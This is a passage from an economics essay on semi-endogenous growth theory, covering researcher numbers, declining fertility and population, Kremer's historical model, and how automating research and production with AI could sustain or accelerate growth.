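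In that forecast, the contribution of ideas to growth falls from its present 1 percent a year to one third of a percent. With β at 3, the formula gives 29 years for the first half of this fall. The second half takes much longer, and after a century ideas would still add 0.44 percent a year. So if Jones's numbers are right, the end of gains from schooling, employment and allocation would slow growth substantially within a generation, but growth would take more than a century to get close to 0.3 percent.

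### Growth in the number of researchers

The rising share of workers in research is the largest of the temporary sources of growth and has the most room left to increase. According to June figures from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, researchers made up 1.1 percent of employment in the average member country in 2024, up from 0.8 percent in 2015. If the workforce stopped growing while the number of researchers kept rising by 3 percent a year, the rate in Jones's accounting, researchers would make up a tenth of all workers after about 75 years and the whole workforce after about 150. The share has to level off eventually, but not necessarily in the next few decades.

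Jones saw signs that research was already growing more slowly, because research employment grew at a lower rate after 2003 in both the United States and the OECD as a whole. If the lower rates were permanent, long-run economic growth would fall by the same proportion as growth in research employment did, which is 38 percent using the US figures and 32 percent using the OECD figures.

More recent data look better. Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026) gives the total increase in researchers in several countries over roughly the last decade of data, and the final column converts these increases to yearly rates. "World" in Jones's data means the OECD, China and Russia.

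| | 1981–2003 | 2003–2018 | Latest decade or so |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.7% (2013–2022) |
| OECD | 4.1% | 2.8% | – |
| "World" | 3.2% (from 1991) | 3.0% | – |
| European Union | – | – | 3.9% (2014–2024) |
| South Korea | – | – | 4.3% (2013–2023) |
| Japan | – | – | 0.6% (2013–2023) |
| China | – | – | above 7% (2013–2023) |

The American slowdown that Jones reported seems to have ended. Japan is the exception among these countries, and its population is shrinking.

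The spending data are less encouraging. OECD countries spent 2.7 percent of their GDP on research in 2024, the same share as in 2020 (OECD 2026, March figures). If that share stays constant and wages rise as fast as output per worker, research effort, measured as spending divided by wages, grows only as fast as the number of workers, far less than 3 percent a year. Neither measure is clearly better. Headcounts leave out equipment, and they can rise when firms relabel existing jobs as research. The spending comparison covers only four years, and the pandemic inflated the 2020 ratio by reducing GDP. Public money may also become scarcer, since OECD governments cut their research budgets by 4.1 percent after inflation in 2024, although businesses do almost three quarters of the research.

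Much of the recent growth in research has been in China, which had 3.01 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2023, more than any other country in Eurostat's comparison. PPI, a Washington think tank, calculates from OECD data that Chinese research spending rose from $608 billion in 2020 to $781 billion in 2023, after inflation. This was over 40 percent of the worldwide increase. By 2024 China was spending about as much on research as the United States after adjusting for Chinese prices, but only half as much at market exchange rates. The OECD warns that the price adjustment was designed for GDP, not for research.

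It is unclear how much this adds to growth at the frontier. Jones left China out of his main comparison because he did not know how much of its research had gone into catching up with technology elsewhere. The long-run figures are also unreliable. According to CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, Chinese statisticians covered only large and medium-sized firms before 2000, and in 2009 they adopted a new definition of a researcher and surveyed more organisations. Both changes fall within the period of Jones's "world" series.

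### A shrinking population

The forecast of 0.3 percent assumes that the population keeps growing by 1 percent a year. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) found that if the population shrinks instead, knowledge approaches a ceiling and income per person stops rising, even when β is zero. With a constant population, neither theory implies a ceiling.

A population that shrinks by a constant percentage can do only a limited amount of research in total. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 0.5 percent a year. Next year's research is 99.5 percent of this year's, the following year's is about 99 percent, and so on. Counting this year, the total is equivalent to 200 years of research at today's level (1/0.005).

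The idea production function turns this total into a stock of knowledge. Let β be 3, λ be 1, today's stock of knowledge be 1 and its present growth rate be 1 percent. Under these assumptions, each year of research at today's level adds 3 × 0.01, or 0.03, to the cube of the stock:

A³ = 1 + 0.03 × 200 = 7

A = 7^(1/3) ≈ 1.9

Knowledge never reaches twice today's level. If income rises in proportion to knowledge, people in the distant future would be about 1.9 times as rich as people now, a smaller gain than 35 years of 2 percent growth would bring. With β at zero, growth would fall in proportion to the number of researchers, from 1 percent now towards zero, and knowledge would end at e², or about 7.4, times today's level.

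The next table compares this case with two others. In all three, ideas initially raise incomes by 1 percent a year and β is 3.

| Years from now | Researchers grow 1% a year | Researchers constant | Researchers fall 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.56% | 0.40% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| 200 | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| Income after 200 years (now = 1) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
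| Highest income ever | No limit | No limit | 1.9 |

For the first 50 years, it makes little difference whether the population grows or shrinks. Growth falls by almost half even when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent a year, because keeping growth steady requires a rise of 3 percent a year. Population decline determines what happens later. In the last column, growth drops below 0.1 percent after about 165 years, which is stagnation in the strict sense.

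Jones uses a faster decline of 1 percent a year for his main illustration. Incomes then end up 60 to 90 percent above today's level, or 170 percent above it if β is zero. He also reports that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, or around 250 years if β is zero, but those times match his formula for a decline of 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, the halfway point comes after about 50 to 100 years.

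Jones argues that a shrinking population would not keep getting richer by having more machines and buildings per person. That could continue only if the population shrank faster than capital wears out. Capital loses 3 to 5 percent or more of its value each year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent or less.

Governments might also try to raise the birth rate. In the model, parents have too few children because they ignore the benefit that strangers would get from those children's ideas. A government could correct this if it acted early enough. After the population has declined for a long time, new ideas are so few compared with the existing stock that an additional child adds almost nothing to other people's incomes, and even a government that weighed every cost and benefit would let the decline continue. However, the model is deliberately simple and treats ideas as the only benefit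 that parents overlook. Real governments have other reasons to want more births, such as paying for pensions.

### Birth rates and population forecasts

The global birth rate is close to the level below which the world's population would eventually shrink. Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that it fell from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, and that two thirds of people live in countries below the level that keeps a population constant. That level is about 2.1 in rich countries and somewhat higher where more children die young. At 1.8 births per woman, the American rate in the late 2010s, a population would shrink by roughly 0.5 percent a year once its age structure had adjusted, assuming no migration and 30 years between generations.

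Population keeps growing for decades after births fall below replacement, because large generations of young people have yet to have children. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put world fertility at 2.3 and noted that 63 countries and areas had already passed their peak population. AP's *World population is projected to grow* (2024) summarised the forecast as a rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. This implies average population growth of about 0.4 percent a year until the peak. With γ at one third, that would sustain income growth of only 0.13 percent a year, less than half of Jones's 0.3 percent.

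The population may start to decline sooner than the UN projects. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that humanity has probably already fallen below replacement fertility, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They separated a worldwide trend from the trends of 236 countries since 1950, and found that 219 of the country trends were downward and that none had levelled off. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades before the UN's date, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). In 37 countries with recent data, there were 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected.

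Nobody can forecast births a century ahead with confidence. Families with many children might become a larger share of the population. Jones gives the example of ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. But Geruso and Spears find no case in which lifetime births per woman fell to a low level and then recovered. Policies to encourage births often change when women have children more than how many they have. These patterns are good evidence about the next few decades, but low fertility is too recent to show what happens over many generations.

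In a chapter written for longtermists, Geruso and Spears (2023) add that a small population faces a danger separate from slow growth, because a catastrophe that a large population would survive could wipe it out.

### Countries with fewer births have grown faster

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two colleagues found no harm from falling birth rates over the past seventy years. According to an MIT summary of their paper, *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), countries where the birth rate was lower by one birth per 100 people had about 22 percent higher output per working-age adult 40 years later. Firms short of young workers adopted more labour-saving technology.

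This is evidence against the common fear that an ageing country must become less productive, but it does not test Jones's model, because ideas spread between countries. If fewer births in Italy mean fewer Italian inventors, Italy and its neighbours lose the same ideas, so comparing them cannot reveal the loss. Only the total number of inventors in the world matters for the frontier, so there is no comparison group.

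Another of their results fits Jones's model better. They compared countries by how many people each lost in the Second World War. Military deaths, mostly of young men, were associated with higher output per person later, while civilian deaths, which reduced the population without changing its age structure much, were associated with lower output. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a shortage of young workers, not a smaller population, encourages firms to automate. Any such benefit would disappear if the age structure eventually stabilized while the population kept shrinking.

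### Untapped talent

Far more people could do research than do it now. Jones notes that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. The United States, western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. He considers what would happen if economic development multiplied the number of researchers by three or seven. With γ at one third, incomes would eventually be 44 percent higher (3^(1/3) ≈ 1.44) or 91 percent higher (7^(1/3) ≈ 1.91). If half of the gain came within a century, it would raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points over that period.

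China has already used part of this opportunity. It has about 2 researchers for every thousand people, compared with 5 in the European Union, so at today's population it could more than double its number of researchers by matching that ratio. But the UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. Even at the EU's current ratio, it would then have about 3 million researchers, the same number as in 2023. India has more room to expand. According to the OECD, scientists, engineers and computing professionals make up less than 2 percent of India's employment, compared with about 7 percent across OECD countries.

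Women are another source of talent. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Félix Brouillette that women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors on patents in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Brouillette calculated that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 points a year to American growth over the next century. A simpler calculation gives 0.2 points. If women became inventors as often as men, and the number of men stayed the same, there would be about 76 percent more inventors. With γ at one third, this would eventually raise incomes by 21 percent, or 0.2 points a year over a century. The gap is also narrower in research jobs than in patents. Eurostat reports that women were already about a third of researchers in the European Union in 2023, so matching the number of men there would mean only about 31 percent more researchers.

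Within rich countries, children who meet inventors while growing up are more likely to become inventors. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three colleagues found that girls, children from poor neighbourhoods and children of some races had less contact with inventors, even when their mathematics scores were just as good. Recruiting from these groups should not lower the average ability of researchers in the way that Ekerdt and Wu describe, because the barriers these groups face keep out talented people.

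Karnofsky calls this an increase in the "effective population" and expects more from it than from reforms to scientific culture and institutions. Jones's two estimates together would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, about twice what population growth contributes in his accounting. The estimates overlap, because half of the missing talent in China and India is female, and only the first covers the whole world. Even so, untapped talent could plausibly keep growth near 1 percent for much of this century. But this is a level effect, so it would only delay stagnation if the population were shrinking.

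### Larger estimates of γ

A higher γ would raise every growth forecast in this section. Jones cites two studies that estimated γ from sudden movements of people. One used European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 and found values from 0.7 to 1.3. The other used the settlement of German refugees in West Germany after the Second World War, which was close to random, and found 0.89. With population growth of 1 percent a year, these values imply long-run growth of 0.7 to 1.3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

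These studies have an advantage over national accounting, because the movement of people had little to do with how fast each place would otherwise have grown. But they compare regions, and a town that gains immigrants may also attract firms and workers from nearby towns. Its income then rises partly at their expense, so the national gain is smaller than the local one. Jones suggests this is why the studies' estimates are so much higher than his own.

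They are also hard to reconcile with his accounting. If γ were 1.3, workforce growth of 1 percent a year would by itself have raised ideas by 1.3 percent a year, but ideas grew by only 1.0 percent. The share of workers in research must then have fallen since the 1950s, but it rose by every available count. If γ were 0.7, the research share could have grown by about 0.4 percent a year, still far less than the recorded increase.

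A higher γ also raises the level at which incomes stop growing in a shrinking population. With λ at 1 and the number of researchers falling by 0.5 percent a year, incomes would level off at 1.9 times today's level if γ were one third, 2.6 times if it were 0.7, and 3.4 times if it were 1.3. Growth would still end at any value of γ if the number of people kept falling.

### Unrecorded research

Jones's value for γ depends on how fast research effort has grown. Ideas grew by 1.0 percent a year, so γ is 1 divided by the yearly percentage growth of research effort. If true effort grew by 3 percent a year, γ is one third. If it grew by 2 percent, γ is one half and long-run growth is half a percent. If the research share never rose, so that effort grew only as fast as the workforce, γ is 1 and long-run growth is 1 percent, half the historical rate.

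As with β, unrecorded research changes the estimate of γ only if it has grown at a different rate from recorded research. Since the 1980s, Americans have been starting fewer companies relative to the size of the economy. If the unrecorded work of starting companies has shrunk relative to recorded research, true research effort has grown more slowly than recorded effort, and γ is above one third.

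Software may have the opposite effect. The OECD reports that computing professionals rose from 2.0 to 3.1 percent of employment in its average member country between 2017 and 2024. Many of them do not count as researchers, but some write new programs that other people can use at almost no cost, which is research in Romer's sense. Counting this work would make research effort grow faster than the official figures show. The same gain in ideas would then have taken more research, γ would be lower, and growth would eventually settle below 0.3 percent.

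## Growth models in which machines do research

The forecasts of 0.3 percent growth or less assume that people do all the research and that the number of people does not depend on output. For most of history it did, because farmers who learned to grow more food could raise more children, and some of those children had new ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models this feedback and compares the model with estimates of world population going back a million years.

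Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population, which means β is zero. He also assumed, following Malthus, that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. If landowners receive a third of all income, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people at the same standard of living.

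Together these assumptions imply that the population growth rate is proportional to population, so it doubles when population doubles. The table shows Kremer's figures for comparison. If the model were exactly right, the last column, the growth rate divided by population, would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
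| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The last column varies by a factor of less than four while population rises a thousandfold. The fit is worse than it looks in the table, because Kremer's full list includes several periods when population stagnated or fell, such as the century of the Black Death. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster technological progress.

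The feedback worked only as long as people turned extra output into extra children. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to adjust, so rapid progress lifts incomes above subsistence. Richer parents then have fewer children, and population growth falls. With about 8.2 billion people alive now, the historical ratio would imply population growth of 4 or 5 percent a year, but actual growth is below 1 percent. David Roodman recounts in a report for Open Philanthropy that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended the old trend and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite in 2026.

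Machine researchers could restore the feedback, because extra output can build more of them, just as it once fed more children.

### Doubts about the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the view that growth had been accelerating ever since the invention of farming. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long acceleration. If he is right, history gives less reason to expect another rise.

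Garfinkel also warned that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration if economists estimate one of its parameters from recent data. Kremer's equations show how this could happen. With λ at 1, they give:

population growth ∝ population^(1 − β × land's share of income)

With land's share at one third, growth is proportional to population when β is zero and to population^(2/3) when β is 1. When β is 3, the modern estimate, the exponent is zero and growth does not accelerate. But if land's share is one tenth, a value Kremer uses as an example, growth still accelerates when β is 3.

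It may be a mistake to apply the modern β to the distant past. The economist Philip Trammell said on Epoch AI's podcast that he used to compare Kremer's β of about zero with the modern value of 3 and conclude that ideas were getting harder to find at an increasing rate. He now thinks the two figures measure different things, because ancient growth meant more of the same thing, human beings, whereas modern growth comes mostly from new and better goods.

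Garfinkel's critics accepted many of his doubts about the data but not his conclusion. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under Garfinkel's post that a series of separate eras, each with its own constant growth rate, fits the better-documented centuries since 1500 very poorly. In another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman pointed out that growth accelerates without limit if it rises with output^B for any B above zero, so it does not have to be proportional to output. He estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. But when he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was near the top of the range it predicted. He therefore accepts that growth may have risen in separate episodes, and that these may all be over. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit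 with accelerating growth.

Forecasts of an acceleration that extend the ancient trend depend on those data being right. The growth models that economists apply to AI instead use modern estimates of β and assumptions about which jobs machines can do.

### Automating research alone

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2019 how automation changes the idea production function, and Jones gives a short version. Research consists of many tasks. Machines do a share α of them and people do the rest. (Earlier, α stood for capital's share of income.) With λ and σ at 1, and K for the stock of machines:

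growth of A = A^(−β) × K^α × R^(1−α)

People still make all the goods, so output is proportional to A × L. In the long run the stock of machines grows in step with output, so K is proportional to A × L as well. The number of researchers, R, is a fixed share of the population L. Putting these into the equation gives:

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) × (A × L)^α × L^(1−α) = A^(−(β − α)) × L

This is the original equation with β − α in place of β. Better technology makes society richer, a richer society buys more research machines, and the extra machines offset part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If population grows at a rate n, steady growth becomes:

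g = n/(β − α)

Growth rises as α approaches β. If α equals β, growth rises in proportion to population but never becomes infinite. If α exceeds β, there is no steady growth rate, and knowledge accelerates until it becomes infinite at a finite date, which Jones calls a singularity.

Growth accelerates without limit once α, the share of research tasks that machines do, exceeds β. That threshold is 20 percent for computer chips, where β is 0.2, but the American economy can never reach it, because its β is 3 and α cannot exceed 1. With β at 3, long-run growth is n/3 with no automation and n/2 with complete automation, where n is the population growth rate. If population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research completely raises long-run growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent, a quarter of the historical rate. If population is constant, growth still fades to zero, but more slowly.

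The value for chips cannot be used for the whole economy, since doubling the density of chips does not double output. For the economy, the condition is easier to apply in terms of γ, the percentage gain in long-run income from 1 percent more researchers. Whatever the values of λ and σ, growth accelerates without limit if αγ is above 1, and otherwise the growth rate is γn/(1 − αγ). The table shows the results for the estimates of γ discussed earlier, assuming population growth of 1 percent. The value of 0.6 for Ekerdt and Wu's estimate comes from *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023).

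| Source of the estimate | γ | Growth, no automation | Growth, half of research automated | Growth, all of research automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's national accounting | 0.33 | 0.33% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, adjusting for researchers' ability | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| German refugees after 1945 | 0.89 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Immigration to the United States, highest estimate | 1.3 | 1.3% | 3.7% | Accelerates without limit |

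Uncertainty about γ matters far more once machines do the research. The highest estimate implies four times as much growth as the lowest without automation, but with full automation the estimates imply growth ranging from half a percent to unlimited. Excluding the two migration estimates, which are probably too high for a whole economy, growth with full automation would be at most 1.5 percent, lower than the United States has typically had.

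### A temporary surge

These are long-run rates, and growth could be much faster for a while during the change from human to machine researchers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP, so it could rise a long way before a shortage of people to build chips became the main constraint.

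Suppose research effort rises 100-fold overnight and then stays constant. Suppose also that ideas were adding 1 percent a year to income beforehand and that β is three times λ, in line with US data.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth immediately after the rise | 100% | 10% |
| Growth after 10 years | 3.2% | 4% |
| Knowledge after 10 years (now = 1) | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Years until growth is back to 1% | 33 | 60 |

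In both cases knowledge ends up about 4.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been, a very large level effect. Even a temporary surge could therefore triple incomes in a decade if λ is close to 1. The historical data cannot separate λ from β, so they do not show which column is more accurate. Trammell and Korinek add that a surge in research might bring forward the invention of machines that can do every other kind of work, which could make the acceleration permanent.

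### Automating goods production as well

With β at 3, automated research fails to sustain an acceleration because people still make the goods. Their number limits output, and output limits how many research machines society can build. If machines also make the goods, including more machines, output is proportional to A × K. Suppose society invests a constant share s of its output, and ignore wear and tear:

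growth of K = s × A

Even if technology, A, stayed constant, the number of machines would grow by a constant percentage every year. Research effort would grow at the same rate, because the machines do the research, and this alone would keep knowledge growing however large β is. As A rises, each machine builds more machines per year, so research effort and knowledge both grow faster.

With λ at 1, the economy tends towards a path on which the growth of A is proportional to A itself. Since the growth of A equals K × A^(−β), apart from a constant, K must then grow 1 + β times as fast as A. This gives:

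growth of A = s × A/(1 + β)

A quantity that grows in this way becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive β. The table shows how β affects that date if the number of machines initially grows by 8 percent a year, an illustrative rate.

| β | Initial growth of knowledge | Initial growth of output | Years until output grows by 30% a year | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
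| 0.2 | 6.7% | 14.7% | 8 | 15 |
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 2% | 10% | 33 | 50 |
| 7 | 1% | 9% | 70 | 100 |

A high β delays the acceleration but does not prevent it, even when β is 7, the value for research on corn seed. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues are good evidence that automated research would not bring a lasting acceleration if people still had to make the goods, but they are very weak evidence against an acceleration in an economy where machines do nearly all the work. Anyone who expects stagnation despite AI has to argue that machines will not replace most human labour, or that something other than a lack of researchers will limit growth.

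Machines would not have to do everything. If machines do all the research and the population is constant, Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that growth accelerates without limit when:

capital's share of goods production + λ/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They take λ/β to be 0.32, so capital's share must exceed 0.68, about twice its present level. If machines did only half the research, the required share would be 0.84. These thresholds assume that inputs substitute for one another fairly well, which may be wrong if some essential tasks are hard to automate.

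Natural resources are the most obvious input that nobody can multiply. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If machines replaced all labour, capital's share could rise to about 95 percent, well above the threshold. Kremer's model has the same condition, with people in place of machines. With β at 3, the feedback fails if land's share is a third or more, but 5 percent is far below that. Resources might become harder to replace as everything else grew more abundant. Their share of income would then rise, and growth would eventually slow even with full automation, though Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

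Full automation could also happen without rapid progress in AI. Trammell and Korinek argue that if engineers can build machines that do all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable. A machine that cost three times as much as the worker it replaced would become competitive after about 55 years of wage growth at 2 percent. But if incomes levelled off at 1.9 times today's, as they would in the example of a shrinking population with β at 3, such a machine would never pay for itself.

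### Feedback between fields of research

Jones's version of the model has one kind of technology and one β. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several connected sectors, where advances in one make research in the others more productive. Davidson and colleagues call growth "explosive" if it keeps accelerating, whether or not it reaches 30 percent a year.

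Automation strengthens two feedback loops in this model. In the technological loop, better technology in each sector speeds up research in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

A simplified example with two sectors shows how automating a small share of chip research can make progress accelerate. Suppose the effective amount of AI research depends on chip efficiency multiplied by software efficiency. Machines do all software research, and 1 percent more research effort eventually makes software 0.9 percent more efficient. On its own, this feedback would fade, because each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. But machines also do 5 percent of chip research. In chips, 1 percent more effort has yielded about 5 percent more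 efficiency, so a 1 percent increase in machine effort makes chips 0.25 percent more efficient. The two gains add up to 1.15 percent, so each round is larger than the last and progress accelerates. The 0.9 figure is invented, and the example leaves out the economic loop, which would strengthen the feedback further.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress. When machines did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread to further tasks fast enough.

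The contrast with Jones's calculation, in which even full automation of research adds little to growth, comes largely from different values of β. Returns to research have diminished far more slowly in software and chips than in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen by about half each year, which amounts to a doubling of efficiency, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly. This suggests that λ/β for software is above 1. But the researchers also had more computers for experiments each year. If the extra computers produced part of the gains, the returns to research effort alone are lower, and λ/β might be below 1.

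The simulation shows what would follow if machines took over software research, but it does not predict when they will. Its six-year figure also depends on AI progress spreading to the rest of the economy. The huge rise in chip density since 1971 never sped up American productivity growth for more than a decade at a time. A jump in the efficiency of AI could have a similarly modest effect if people still had to do most other work.

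### How fast machine workers could multiply

Faster technological progress is only one of three routes to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider. They also ask whether output could grow by 30 percent a year with no technological progress at all, simply because society builds digital workers much faster than people have children. In their model it could, if:

cost of one digital worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000

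Dividing the brain's computing rate, about 10^15 operations per second, by the computing power that a dollar bought in 2023 gives an estimated cost of about $15,000 per worker. Under the formula, society must then invest at least 20 percent of its output, which many rich countries already do.

The uncertainty in these inputs is much larger than the margin. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, at the high end of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use, a digital worker costs $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. That cost would fall with the price of computing, which was halving every 2.5 years and at that rate would drop tenfold in a little over eight years. The estimate also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of a spot-welding robot at about $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one, the required investment would be about 83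 percent of output. Explosive growth by this route is therefore much more plausible for computer work than for manual work, unless robots become far cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu's third route is a single jump in output. If machines took over nine tenths of all tasks and became extremely productive at them, people could concentrate on the remaining tenth. They calculate that output would rise 100-fold if bottlenecks were moderately strong. The jump would not permanently raise the growth rate, but if it took less than about 18 years, growth over that period would average more than 30 percent a year, compared with less than 5 percent if it took a century. This argument is the weakest of the three, as they acknowledge, because it assumes both the size of the jump and its speed.

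They examine nine objections, among them limited resources, a preference for goods and services made by people, and the difficulty of making AI systems behave as intended. They take regulation especially seriously, but think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have strong economic and military reasons to allow AI. They cite as a precedent Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans, and Britain had dropped them by the 1840s. But those bans were meant to keep technology from foreigners, whereas AI regulation would restrict the use of AI at home. A government can much more easily stop its own hospitals and courts from replacing staff with software than stop blueprints from crossing a border, and such rules could keep capital's share of production below the threshold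 for a long time.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they caution against placing much confidence in that estimate.

### Reliance on one model

Most of these results come from variants of the same semi-endogenous model. Trammell complained to Epoch AI that the debate about AI has relied too heavily on it. The model assumes that growth is slow because there are too few researchers, so adding billions of machine researchers is bound to speed up growth. He considers the model closer to the truth than its main rival, but thinks economists should consider other models.

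In the rival models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, growth is slow because inventors need time to profit from their inventions. If a better product appeared every month, no firm could recover the cost of developing one. Firms therefore invest in research only as long as new products arrive slowly enough to be worth inventing. Many of these models already treat equipment as the only input to research, so replacing human researchers with machines changes nothing. Trammell and Korinek describe one by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which partial automation of research reduces growth. Each invention takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly that a firm earns by completing the other stage, so firms invest less. Trammell sees signs of the same problem among AI companies, which spend heavily on models that competitors soon overtake.

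This limit seems easier to remove than a shortage of ideas. Governments already pay for research that firms would find unprofitable, and cheap machine researchers would reduce the revenue each invention needs to cover its research costs.

Trammell also objects that the standard model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With any λ above zero, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. He thinks this cannot be right, because any number of engineers sent to improve an assembly line would make limited progress in that time. If some experiments have to follow one another, growth may have a maximum speed that extra researchers can approach but not exceed. The 100 percent first-year growth calculated for a 100-fold rise in research would probably exceed such a limit.

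The maximum may rise with technology. Human researchers exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, and Trammell and Korinek suggest that an AI system could use more computing power by becoming one larger mind instead of many separate ones. Such a system might duplicate less work, which would mean a higher λ. It might also combine more existing ideas than a person can hold in mind, which would mean a lower β. But researchers learn a great deal from how products perform in ordinary use, and this information accumulates only as fast as the economy produces and sells them. Economists have estimated β and λ only for human researchers, so they do not know whether the values for machines would be higher or lower.

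A limit on the speed of research would not prevent acceleration if machines also made all the goods. Suppose technology could never improve by more than 1 percent a year. The growth rate of the number of machines would still be proportional to the level of technology. At that limit, it would rise by 1 percent a year, going from 8 percent to 16 percent in 70 years. In Trammell and Korinek's comparison of models, automating production raises growth in nearly every case, but the effect of automating research alone varies from almost nothing to unlimited acceleration.

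### If there are only so many ideas

Infinite output at a finite date is physically impossible, so any model that predicts it must fail before then. Jones considers the possibility that technology has a maximum level, A_max. Fully automated research would reach that level in finite time. After that, output would equal A_max × K, and the economy would grow at a constant percentage rate, only by building more machines.

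The speed would depend on how much further technology can improve. In the example where β is 3 and the number of machines initially grows by 8 percent a year, suppose the best possible technology is only twice as good as today's. The economy would reach that limit after 25 years, and output would then grow by 16 percent a year, which falls short of explosive growth. If the best technology were ten times as good as today's, the economy would reach it after 45 years, and output would then grow by 80 percent a year.

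Growth at a constant percentage rate would still need an unlimited supply of materials and energy. Once technology has stopped improving, even a small dependence on a fixed resource would end this growth. Each additional machine adds less output than the last because it has fewer resources to work with. Eventually all new investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and output stops rising. A fully automated economy could therefore stagnate too, but at far higher incomes than those at which a shrinking human population would run out of new ideas.

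## Past automation and the tasks that hold growth back

Machines have been taking over human work for more than a century, yet American income per person has grown by only about 2 percent a year. Anyone who expects AI to speed up growth has to explain why earlier machines did not, an objection Jones (2026) takes seriously in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, the transistor and the internet changed how people live, but none of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Nor did the many inventions of the period that automated part of the work of finding new ideas, such as better scientific instruments.

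They may instead have kept growth from falling as ideas got harder to find, and AI might simply be the next invention to do so. In slides for a talk based partly on the essay, Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. He thinks AI could well raise growth, but probably slowly.

### Weak links

His reason is that production depends on weak links, tasks that are essential and hard to replace with more of something else. Suppose a machine in an office drafts each report in an hour, and a person then checks it for an hour. If the machine becomes ten times faster, a report takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, and the office produces 1.8 times as many. If drafting takes no time at all, output only doubles, because each report still needs an hour of checking.

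Economists measure the strength of this effect by the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε (epsilon). When the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to the others, firms use ε percent more of it relative to the others. In the office example, ε is one half. If ε is below 1, firms spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper. This has happened with computers, whose share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent now, although computing power has grown enormously.

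Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stayed the same:

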